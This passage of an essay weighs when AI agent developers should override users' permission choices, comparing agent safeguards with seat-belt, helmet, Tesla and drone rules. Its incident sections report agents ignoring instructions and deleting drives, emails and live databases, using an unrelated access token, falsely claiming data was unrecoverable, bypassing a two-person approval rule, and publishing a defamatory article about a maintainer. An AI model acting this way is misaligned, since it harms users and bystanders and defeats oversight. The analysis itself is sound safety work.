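| Bypass mode, in a terminal | Claude Code asks the user | It asks, and denies the command after two minutes without an answer, but the user can turn the prompt off |
| Auto mode, in a terminal | The automated reviewer decides | By default it asks, with the same time limit |
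| PowerShell (a Windows command line), when the target is the home folder or a system folder | Claude Code denies the command in every mode | No change |

In September, Anthropic described the check as a guard "against model error". That reason concerns the agent's reliability rather than the user's competence, and it fits Mill's reasoning about the unsafe bridge. But users who had deliberately opted out of all prompts still got this one. In an unattended session, nobody is there to answer the prompt, so it works much like a refusal.

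Because users can turn the prompt off, it no longer overrides the choice of anyone determined to work without it. Anthropic tells people to turn it off only in an isolated environment that contains nothing they need to keep. The settings in a downloaded project can't turn it off for them, and Claude Code displays a notice whenever a session starts with the prompt off. The repeated notice is better evidence of continuing consent than the one-time bypass-mode dialog.

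Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain why it added the switch. One likely reason is that deleting everything in a disposable container does no harm, so the prompt there is only a nuisance. Anthropic had also extended the check to more commands and to external drives, which probably means more false alarms and therefore more reason to let users skip it.

The PowerShell rule is harder to explain. Claude Code denies the deletion without asking, and the user can't allow it by confirming that she wants it. Programmers who work in PowerShell understand their own folders as well as other programmers understand theirs, so no view about consent could justify treating them differently. The difference is more likely an accident of how the software developed. The rule has little practical effect because the user can delete the folder herself, but it is among the least justified of the product's overrides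 despite being one of the firmest.

### Codex, Kiro, Cursor and ChatGPT

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox than on approval prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults in mid-2026: the agent can change files only in the project folder, has no network access, and must ask before going further. OpenAI also bases its advice on whether the user could undo a mistake. It recommends letting the agent edit folders that are under version control and giving it read-only access to those that aren't. Users can still choose full access, with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI labels "not recommended".

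OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval for actions that a connected app labels as destructive, but it also describes full access as having no approvals. A user would have to test the product to learn which rule applies. OpenAI also states that requests for permission to control an app on the user's screen go to the user, not to the automated reviewer.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that keep its employees' agents inside the sandbox, a limit that outside users may decline. OpenAI is acting here as an employer, not as a developer overriding its users' choices. Still, the settings suggest that it considers full access too dangerous for computers that hold its own secrets, while it leaves customers to judge the danger to their own computers.

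How much an override burdens the user depends on what she has to use instead. Trębacz and colleagues show how much the alternatives to full access can differ, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7, and after 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask only 3 times. The reviewer's protection is imperfect, though, since in OpenAI's tests it denied about 90% of artificial cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions.

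Amazon took the most permissive approach with Kiro. When it released an automated reviewer in November 2026, it left the reviewer off by default and kept the option to trust every tool. Only paying users can use the reviewer, and Kiro charges their plans for the actions it checks. Running everything unchecked is therefore smoother and cheaper than using the reviewer. A surcharge on risk would do the opposite, by making users pay for endangering others. Anthropic stopped charging for review on its individual and team plans in August, although other customers could still pay for it through their usage. Cursor's makers turned their reviewer on by default for new users, and Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at all.

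Consumer products can be stricter. When Michael and Roesner tried to get ChatGPT to send an email by telling it the message was safe and benign, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. OpenAI may have had a reason to refuse despite the sender's consent, since the recipient never chose the agent's settings, but the refusal protected nobody if the message was in fact harmless.

Some products also deny users the option to be more careful. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permission rules for the browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls, and so no way to approve or refuse the agent's actions there. Staufer and colleagues found that users of 5 of the 30 agents in their index could not easily step in once the agent had started. Withholding these controls is harder to defend than overriding a user's choice, because a developer can hardly tell users to take responsibility for an agent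 they can't easily stop.

### Apple and the whole disk

A company that built neither the agent nor the model can also set limits. In October 2026, Apple announced further controls on Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that largely bypasses the system's protections for private data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that users will have to take explicit action before a program gets this access. Apple linked the change to increasingly capable and autonomous agents but did not say how the controls would work.

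Apple gave two reasons. First, the permission exists to let backup programs work, but some software makers use it in ways that expose files, emails and browsing history without users fully understanding what they have allowed. This reason is soft paternalism, and Apple says it wants people to "make informed decisions about their own data and privacy". Second, a communication app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to, and a clearer explanation to the user may not protect those people.

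Apple's controls override the agent's developer more directly than they override the user. A developer that wants its agent to read the whole disk easily can't arrange this on its own, and even a user who is happy with the developer's arrangement has to go through Apple's steps. As long as the steps are short, they inconvenience the user but don't block access.

Users can escape one developer's limit by switching to a rival agent, but Apple's rule applies to every agent on a Mac. That makes the rule more effective and its mistakes more harmful, since replacing a computer is much harder than replacing a program. Apple knows less than the developer about what a given agent does with the files, and a single permission has to cover both a backup program and an agent that reads email. Apple also sells its own AI features. If those features don't have to go through the same steps, rival developers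 could fairly question Apple's motives.

### Who the limits protect

OpenAI tells Codex users to choose their settings "based on your risk tolerance". Gomes and McPeak say that Cursor's reviewer should be more lenient when the stakes are low. Giri and Raina write that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". These principles are sensible for a user who endangers only herself, but OpenAI's leaves out the risk tolerance of everyone else. Trębacz and colleagues hope that people will one day trust agents with the same permissions as employees. That ideal suggests that someone other than the individual user should set an agent's permissions, since employees don't normally choose their own access to a company's systems.

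The limits themselves rest on a mixture of reasons:

| Limit | Reason that could justify it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code bars bypass mode with administrator rights | Harm to the user, and to others on a shared machine | Firm outside a recognised sandbox |
| Claude Code asks before deleting a critical folder in bypass mode | The user almost certainly doesn't want the deletion | The user can turn it off |
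| Claude Code denies such a deletion in PowerShell | The same, but it applies even if she does want it | Firm |
| Auto mode suspends very broad rules | The user's choices conflict | Applies only in auto mode |
| Auto mode never approves sending secrets to outsiders | Harm to clients, employers and customers | Applies only in auto mode |
| Auto mode blocks risky changes to shared systems | Harm to colleagues and customers | The user can often approve a specific action |
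| Codex asks before destructive actions in connected apps | Harm to the user and to others who rely on the app | Unclear under full access |
| ChatGPT refused to send an email | Possible harm to the recipient | Firm when Michael and Roesner tried it |
| Apple requires an explicit grant of disk access | Poor understanding, and the privacy of correspondents | The user can still grant it |

Mill and Feinberg would find Claude Code's priorities backwards. Its firmest limits mostly protect the user's own machine. The limits that protect other people, such as the one on sending out secrets, apply in auto mode, and a user can avoid them by choosing bypass mode. Claude Code could therefore overrule the freelance programmer to protect her own home folder, but not to protect her client's customer database.

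The explanation is probably technical. Ordinary software can recognise many commands that would delete a home folder, and blocking them seldom stops anything useful. A reviewer looking for leaks has to judge what the data is, who may see it and what the user meant. The reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and a compulsory check that is often wrong would burden many people who endanger nobody.

Still, leaks may be among the easier dangers for an automated reviewer to catch. In Anthropic's early tests, its reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of the real cases of overreach. Anthropic could keep the check for leaks running in bypass mode whenever Claude Code doesn't detect a sandbox. The programmer would keep most of the time bypass mode saves her, and her client's customers would have some protection that didn't depend on her settings.

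## Incidents in which a loosely restricted agent did damage

Companies count approvals and flagged sessions but rarely trace an accident from the user's choice of settings to the final loss, though victims and journalists sometimes do. Six well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve agents with wide permissions. In some of them, the agent ignored a limit the user had asked for, so the user had never accepted the risk.

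### When the user bears the loss

In November 2025, a user known publicly as Tassos M asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear one project's cache of temporary files, and the agent deleted everything on his D: drive. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that he was using Turbo mode, in which the agent did not check with him first. He could recover little of the data, and Google said it was investigating, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*. Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache* reports that Google had released Antigravity nine days earlier and that his backups on another drive covered part of the loss.

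He is the closest real counterpart to the freelance programmer, since he had turned off the checks and lost only his own files. A confirmation prompt like Claude Code's, shown before any command that would erase a whole drive, would probably have saved his files. He wanted to delete only the cache, so even Mill could have accepted the prompt. Google could have added it without withdrawing Turbo mode.

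In July 2026, another user reported on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped a laptop's C: drive. The post is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence on its own. If it is accurate, Google had by then known of a similar danger for nearly eight months, which would weaken any claim that users accepted the danger by choosing a permissive mode.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been more careful. In February 2026, she connected her email to OpenClaw, a free software agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to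 her computer. She says the agent lost her instruction when it compressed its record of the session, which it had to do because the inbox was so large.

Yue said she had become overconfident because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If her explanation is right, that inbox was too small to trigger the fault, so longer testing on it would not have revealed the danger. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people saw too few draws to encounter a rare loss.

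A coding agent also ignored an instruction from Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. In July 2025, he told Replit's agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin ran the business, so the loss was mostly his own, but a leak of the same records would have harmed the people in them.

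The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying users could restore a whole project with one click, and The Stack found the rollback feature described in Replit's introductory documentation. Lemkin therefore misjudged how likely the agent was to obey him and how much he stood to lose.

Yue and Lemkin had typed their limits into a conversation. A model processes such an instruction as one more piece of text when it produces the next command. A permission mode is more dependable because ordinary software enforces it. A developer could remove much of this difference by offering to turn on approval prompts whenever a user writes something like "don't act until I tell you to". This wouldn't override the user's choice, because the prompts would enforce a limit the user had asked for.

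Similar accidents continued into the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who lost 48,218 project files to Claude Code. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the error to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere.

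Cross also reports that in November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. After the mistake, those versions helped him more than any permission setting could have, and they did not limit what he could ask the agent to do.

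### When clients or employers bear it

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 in a test environment. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a password problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

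The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Neither the firms nor their customers had chosen the agent's settings, so the harm to them was an externality, whatever risk Crane had accepted.

It is less clear what Crane himself had accepted. His project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that many people online nevertheless blamed him. They had a point about his backups, since the newest one he could restore by himself was three months old. But he could hardly have accepted a risk that came from a permission he didn't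 know the token had.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. More limited tokens were available, but the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to those too.

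Railway's two-day delay on deleting databases applies to every customer, including those who don't want it. It inconveniences them very little, because they can still delete a database by waiting. It also works whether the request comes from an agent, a script or an employee, so Railway doesn't have to work out what anyone intended. Cursor could have stopped the command with a compulsory approval prompt, but Crane doesn't say in his account of the incident which permission mode he was using, so it isn't clear whether a prompt would have overridden his choice.

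Other agents have confused test systems with live ones. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent with unrestricted rights that made this mistake in July 2026. Backups restored only part of the lost data. Requiring a separate password for the live system would guard against this error while leaving the agent unrestricted in the test system. This works only if the user doesn't store the password where the agent can find it.

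When an employee gives an agent access, the employer may also be harmed. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Both explanations could be true if a person gave the agent more access than its task required.

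### When strangers bear it

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

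The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack article or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the article.

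The operator had taken one of the precautions developers recommend by running the agent in an isolated virtual machine. This protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh, because the agent still had internet access and accounts it could publish from. A developer that allows bypass mode only in a sandbox therefore has to check what the agent can still do outside the sandbox. Otherwise the rule protects only the user, who agreed to the danger, and not the other people the agent could harm.

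Mill and Feinberg would find an override easier to justify here than in the other cases, because the operator had deliberately chosen not to supervise the agent and someone else was harmed. But it would also be among the hardest to enforce. Anyone can modify OpenClaw, so an operator could remove a compulsory review of articles about named people. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. And an operator who replies "dont ask me" might well have approved the article without reading it.

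In the Nx attack of August 2025, the attackers, rather than the agents' owners, chose the risky settings. Malicious versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool, were available for four hours. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity* that these versions searched users' computers for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already installed there, and published the results. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers ran the agents with their approval prompts turned off. Security researchers found 2,349 passwords, keys and other secrets in as many as 1,346 public repositories.

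Bypass mode can therefore endanger people who would never use it. Requiring a user's saved acceptance before a script could start the mode would have blocked the agents of anyone who had never accepted it. But the malicious software also searched for secrets directly, so much of the data might have leaked anyway.

### Which limits would have helped

| Case | What the user had chosen | What the agent did | Who suffered | Could anyone undo it? | Would an override have prevented it? |
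|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Turbo mode, without prompts | Deleted a whole drive | The user | Only in part | Probably, with a prompt before such deletions |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | To approve any action first | Deleted hundreds of emails | The user | Apparently not | Enforcing her own instruction would have |
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes without permission | Deleted a live database | The user's company | Yes, from backups | Enforcing his own instruction would have |
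| PocketOS, April 2026 | Rules against destructive commands, and a token whose power he didn't know | Deleted a live database and its backups | Rental firms and their customers | Yes, about three days later | A delay at the hosting company would have made it easy to undo |
| Nx, August 2025 | Nothing, since attackers turned off the prompts | Served a search for sensitive data | People who installed Nx, and owners of the exposed accounts | No, though owners could replace their keys | In part |
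| matplotlib, February 2026 | Almost no supervision | Published an attack on a named person | A stranger | No | Perhaps, but the operator could have removed it |

Users had clearly given up supervision in only two of the six cases, Antigravity and matplotlib. Yue, Lemkin and Crane had all asked for limits that didn't work, and the people who installed Nx had made no choice about the prompts. On this evidence, developers should first make sure that the limits users ask for work. But the sample may exaggerate how often agents disobey, because an agent that disobeys its user is more newsworthy than one that does what a careless user allowed.

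### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied a much larger collection. They searched two public catalogues of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as they stood in June 2026. Out of 3,754 records, they kept 695 in which an agent's dealings with people had gone wrong. When they checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged, so they probably missed about 230. All 23 fit the study's existing categories.

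Wang and colleagues distinguish 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can count under several:

| When the failure occurs | Kinds of failure and number of incidents |
|---|---|
| While the agent works | Boundary violation (261), unclear source of information (224), unclear role of the agent (88), insufficient control (81), limited visibility (38) |
| Once something has gone wrong | Undetected failure (152), no time to intervene (60), failed attempt to intervene or hand over to a human (42), no effective repair (42) |
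| Over time | Drift in the agent's behaviour (56), unhealthy dependency (54), authority that outgrows its purpose (44) |

A boundary violation occurs when an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent can violate a boundary even while staying within its permissions, as Antigravity did.

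Wang and colleagues define agents broadly, so their total of 261 cases makes permissive modes look more dangerous than they are. They count an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The user was involved at every step in 170 of the cases. The agent took the lead in the other 91, which are closer to what happens in bypass mode.

Boundary violations make up about 38% of incidents whether the user was involved at every step (170 of 453) or not (91 of 242). Users lacked time to intervene in about 1% of the first group (6 of 453) and 22% of the second (54 of 242). Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences because the catalogues are not a fair sample. Still, one would expect this pattern if an unsupervised agent's mistakes took effect before anyone could stop them. Delays and backups deal with this problem directly,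 unlike a warning when the user chooses a mode.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that bypassed a compulsory check. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it avoid a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The rule might have prevented the outage if Amazon's systems had treated the agent as separate from the engineer.

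### Why incident reports can't give a rate

A user can't work out how likely an accident is from incident reports, because they give neither the number of accidents nor the number of sessions. Nobody files a report when an agent tidies a folder without deleting the family photographs, and outsiders don't know how many such sessions there are.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If these came from a million sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 5,300, and if they came from a billion, about 1 in 5.3 million. If only one accident in a hundred becomes public, the true rates would be 1 in 53 and 1 in 53,000. The freelance programmer's odds of 1 in 20,000 fall within this range, but so do odds that would make bypass mode reckless and odds that would make it almost harmless.

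The catalogues miss even some of the accidents that become public. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one catalogue with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. The simplest formula biologists use to estimate animal populations from such overlaps would put the total at about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), while the two lists together contain 30. The real number is probably higher, because both catalogues rely on news reports and so tend to miss the same incidents.

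Whether an accident becomes public also depends on who has it. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as having a modest following on social media, but the story spread because a safety director had lost control of an agent. A freelancer who lost the same emails would probably have told only a few friends. Companies have reasons to keep their own accidents quiet, so many cases that harm clients may stay hidden.

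Permission modes are also hard to compare. According to Wang and colleagues, neither catalogue records how much autonomy the agent had, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the damage, or who bore it. A developer deciding whether to override a user's choice would want to know all four. With this information, researchers could separate harm to users from harm to other people, but they would still need the number of sessions in each mode to compare how dangerous the modes are.

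Individual records can be wrong too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry written partly by AI, refers to "permanent data loss", although Replit had backups. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes the agent as only trying to delete her emails, but Wang and colleagues count more than 200 emails that it irreversibly deleted. Crane published his account before Railway recovered his data. He also treated the agent's written explanation as a confession, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its mistake whether or not it is true. Lemkin's agent gave him a confident but false answer about whether he could restore his data.

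Despite these gaps, one reliable report can be enough to justify a cheap safeguard. Suppose a prompt before deleting a whole drive takes a user ten seconds a year and her time is worth $60 an hour. The prompt costs her 17 cents a year, so it is worthwhile if it prevents a $20,000 loss for one user in 120,000 each year. Withdrawing bypass mode would cost the freelance programmer $2,000 a year, so it would have to prevent such a loss for one in ten users like her each year. A few public accidents make the first rate plausible, but only the developer's own session records could establish the second.

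## Evidence from cars, drones, phones and other products

Agents are too new for anyone to have measured what happens when a developer removes a risky setting. But regulators and manufacturers have made similar decisions about cars, motorcycles, drones and phones, in some cases for more than fifty years. Researchers have often been able to measure how people behaved before and after a restriction began or ended.

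### Cars that wouldn't start without a seat belt

From August 1973, US regulators required new cars to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had used their belts. They saw it as a stopgap until manufacturers could supply airbags. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports what researchers saw at 138 sites around the country:

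| Car | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 model, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 model, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 model, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 model, interlock | 59% |

A second study, in 19 cities, found about 67% belt use in interlock cars. The interlock therefore at least doubled belt use, but across the two studies, 33% to 41% of drivers still went without a belt in cars designed not to start without one. Belt use in these cars also fell over time as owners disconnected or bypassed the device.

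Regulators had funded only one trial beforehand, using rental cars. Belt use was 56% with the interlock and about 50% with a light and buzzer, compared with 23% with neither. But people rarely tamper with a rental car, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. An agent developer that tests a new limit only on its own staff could similarly overestimate how readily users will accept it, because employees can't easily switch to a rival product.

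The device also annoyed people who wore belts. Its sensors could mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and the button for bypassing such faults sometimes failed too, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Time's *SAFETY* reported in 1974 that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 against the interlock after many angry letters.

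The resulting law ended the requirement. It also stopped regulators from accepting an interlock, or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, as a way to meet the safety standard, according to the White House's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file prepared for President Ford. In a later test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second chime wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

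So the backlash against a strict limit also removed a milder one, and regulators could not require longer reminders again until 2012. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, suggests this was a loss. Its researchers lent cars to part-time belt users who had recently received a ticket. A 100-second reminder, an endless reminder and an interlock that held the car to 15 mph each raised belt use by 30% to 34% compared with a brief, intermittent chime. An interlock that blocked the gear shift raised it by 16%. The samples were small, and each driver had each car for only a week. The lead author, David Kidd, thinks many people forget to buckle up, while those who really dislike belts will buckle them behind their backs.

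Interlocks have since come back in a weaker form. According to GM's *Holiday road safety starts with a click* (2025), a feature on its 2025 and 2026 models keeps an unbelted driver from shifting out of park for 20 seconds, then allows it. Chevrolet's *About Buckle to Drive* indicates that many owners can turn the feature off in the settings. Claude Code's prompt before deleting a critical folder instead denies the command when the time runs out. Both designs make sense, because a car that won't move could strand someone in an emergency, while a postponed deletion rarely hurts anyone.

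### Motorcycle helmets before and after repeal

By 1975, 48 states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. The federal government had encouraged these laws by tying highway money to them. Many states later repealed their laws or limited them to younger riders.

In 2000, Florida exempted adults with at least $10,000 of medical cover from its motorcycle helmet law. *Freedom to Ride, Responsibility to Insure* (Klapper, Dardano and colleagues, 2026) reports that motorcyclist deaths there rose 81% over the next three years, compared with 48% nationally. Deaths in Florida were therefore about 22% higher than if they had risen at the national rate (1.81 ÷ 1.48), but these figures aren't adjusted for other differences between Florida and the rest of the country. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet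 law* reports that deaths in Pennsylvania, which changed its law in 2003, rose from 134 in 2002 to 205 in 2005. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that rise came from the repeal and how much from more people riding.

Better evidence comes from Michigan, which in 2012 began letting motorcyclists aged 21 and over ride without a helmet if they had some training or experience and $20,000 of extra medical cover. *The Impact of Michigan’s Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (2017) compared the year before the change with the year after, using police crash reports linked to hospital trauma records. According to Insurance Journal's summary of the results (2016), riding without a helmet doubled a crashed rider's odds of dying and tripled the odds of a head injury, but the overall fatality rate did not change. Urban, in *Study*, adds that trauma centres saw 14%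 more head injuries among motorcyclists.

The unchanged fatality rate is only weak evidence against helmet laws, because a year is a short time in which to detect a change in deaths. Suppose 3,000 riders crash each year, and that 3% of those with helmets die and 6% of those without. If helmet use falls from 95% to 75%, expected deaths rise from about 95 to 113. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such years by about 14 deaths, so researchers could easily miss the extra 18. Serious agent accidents are probably even rarer, so a developer that relaxes a limit and sees no increase in them the following year has little evidence that the change was safe.

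IIHS's *Head injuries rise as riders ditch helmets in Michigan* estimates that 75% of riders still wore a helmet after Michigan's repeal. In Texas and Kentucky, use fell from about 95% to 65%, so the law had been overriding the choice of roughly 30 riders in every 100, who wore a helmet only because it was required. A developer could find the equivalent number for an agent by making a limit optional for a random sample of users and counting how many turn it off.

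Louisiana repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 1999 and restored it in 2004, but the fatality rate did not return to its earlier level. Riders may have lost the habit of wearing helmets, or riding may have become more dangerous for other reasons. Either way, a developer that removes a limit may not regain the old level of safety by restoring it.

### Who pays for the hospital

Supporters of helmet laws often argue that a rider who refuses a helmet also harms the people who pay for his treatment. If that is right, Mill's objection to protecting people from themselves is not enough to rule out these laws.

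Hospitals bear some of the cost. According to Motorcycles.News, a study of Michigan's repeal covered 19,685 crash patients from 2009 to 2015 and compared Michigan with four similar states. Klapper and colleagues report its main result, that the average hospital bill rose by $5,785, or 26%. That implies an increase from about $22,000 to $28,000, so the $20,000 of cover that Michigan requires would not pay for the average stay. About a third of the patients had no auto insurance, according to HealthDay, and their costs often fell on public programmes or the hospitals.

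But the extra amount that other people pay when riders go without helmets is much smaller than the total bill. After Florida's repeal, hospitals billed public and charitable sources $10.5 million over 30 months for about one in five of the riders they admitted. That is $4.2 million a year, or about 26 cents for each of the state's 16 million residents, and it probably includes bills for some riders who wore helmets. Nationally, riders without helmets were more likely than riders with them to have public insurance or none, but Klapper and colleagues say other differences between the two groups may explain this. They also say that nobody has published a current figure for Florida.

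The cost argument for helmet laws could also justify banning skiing or smoking. Klapper and colleagues reply that Florida already requires car drivers, but not motorcyclists, to insure their own medical care. That reply supports compulsory insurance rather than a helmet law, and they explicitly let riders choose whether to wear a helmet. Their suggestions include higher insurance cover for people who ride without one and a trauma fund that riders would pay into.

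This argument is weaker still for agents. No law obliges anyone to rescue a freelance programmer who has wiped her own disk. Her clients may have to wait for their work, but a contract can cover delays. If the developer's support staff spend days recovering her files, the developer can charge her without taking bypass mode away from everyone.

### Whether protected people take more risks

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman gave a different reason to doubt safety rules. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, and he estimated that this had cancelled out practically all the benefit of the safety equipment that American law then required. Some of his data suggested that deaths inside cars had fallen but pedestrian deaths had risen. If the same happens with agents, an override meant to protect users could harm other people.

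Later research has mostly found smaller effects. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws across the United States and found that the laws saved lives inside cars, with no significant evidence of more deaths among other road users. The Michigan results also suggest a smaller effect, since a rider wearing a helmet would have to crash about twice as often to cancel out the helmet's protection against death.

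Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. If it did as well in real use, a user who relied on it would have to give her agent about nine times as many chances to do damage (1 ÷ 0.11) before she was worse off. That is unlikely if she keeps doing the same work, but quite possible if she goes from supervising one agent to leaving ten running overnight. Yan's experiment is weak evidence that safeguards lead people to accept more risk, because people who had written rules for their assistant then approved more of its overreach.

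Peltzman's worry about pedestrians is harder to dismiss, because a sandbox may make a user more willing to leave an agent unsupervised even if the agent can still reach other people over the internet. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran it in a virtual machine and barely watched it, though nobody knows whether the operator would have been more careful without the virtual machine.

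### Tesla's setting for rolling stops

From October 2020, some Tesla owners trying out the company's driver-assistance software could choose a setting that let the car roll through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would do this only if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists. The Drive reported that the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles included this behaviour.

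Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. A software update removed the rolling-stop feature from 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

This is the closest of these cases to a permission mode, because the user chose how boldly an automated system would act, and people outside the car shared the risk. A mistake in the software's check for pedestrians would have recurred in every car that ran it. This weakens any argument Tesla could have made that human drivers often roll through stop signs too and that its software at least checked first. Fifteen months without a known crash is also weak evidence of safety unless somebody counted how many stop signs the cars rolled through.

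The drivers' choice of profile was also a poor sign of what they wanted. Someone who picks a profile called "Average" probably wants the car to drive normally, and may not expect it to break traffic law. The recall disabled only the rolling stops, much as a developer might block one dangerous action in bypass mode and leave the rest of the mode unchanged.

### DJI gives up its no-fly zones

DJI, a leading maker of consumer drones, has instead given pilots more control. From 2013, its software kept drones out of places such as airports and prisons unless the company unlocked the area for a particular pilot. In January 2025, DJI replaced these restrictions in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss (DJI, 2025). It had begun doing the same in Europe a year earlier and says it found no evidence of increased risk there, though it has published no figures to support this.

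In a follow-up post, DJI pointed out that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required no-fly zones. It also said the zones delayed people who were entitled to fly. Even a pilot working for an emergency service could get official permission within seconds and then wait for DJI to review the same flight manually. The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes* reports that DJI processed more than a million unlock requests in 2024, and that no other manufacturer enforced such zones. At five minutes each, reviewing a million requests a year would take more than 40 full-time staff. An agent developer that withdrew bypass mode but let experts apply for it could face a similar workload.

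The figures since then show no obvious surge in drone sightings near airports. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 617 reported sightings for April to June 2025 and 601 for the same months of 2026. The last quarter of 2025 had 304, compared with 382 in the last quarter of 2019. However, these figures don't include the quarters just before the change, and many sightings are doubtful. Investigators found no evidence of a drone in two well-publicised cases in June 2026. Even with the zones in place, drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of the near collisions that airline crews and others reported at the 30 busiest US airports in 2024.

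DroneXL (2026) reports 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of the 218 were over two Los Angeles fires that started before DJI made the change. The other 34 are nearly double the earlier average of 18 a year, which could reflect DJI's decision, a bad fire season or more drones.

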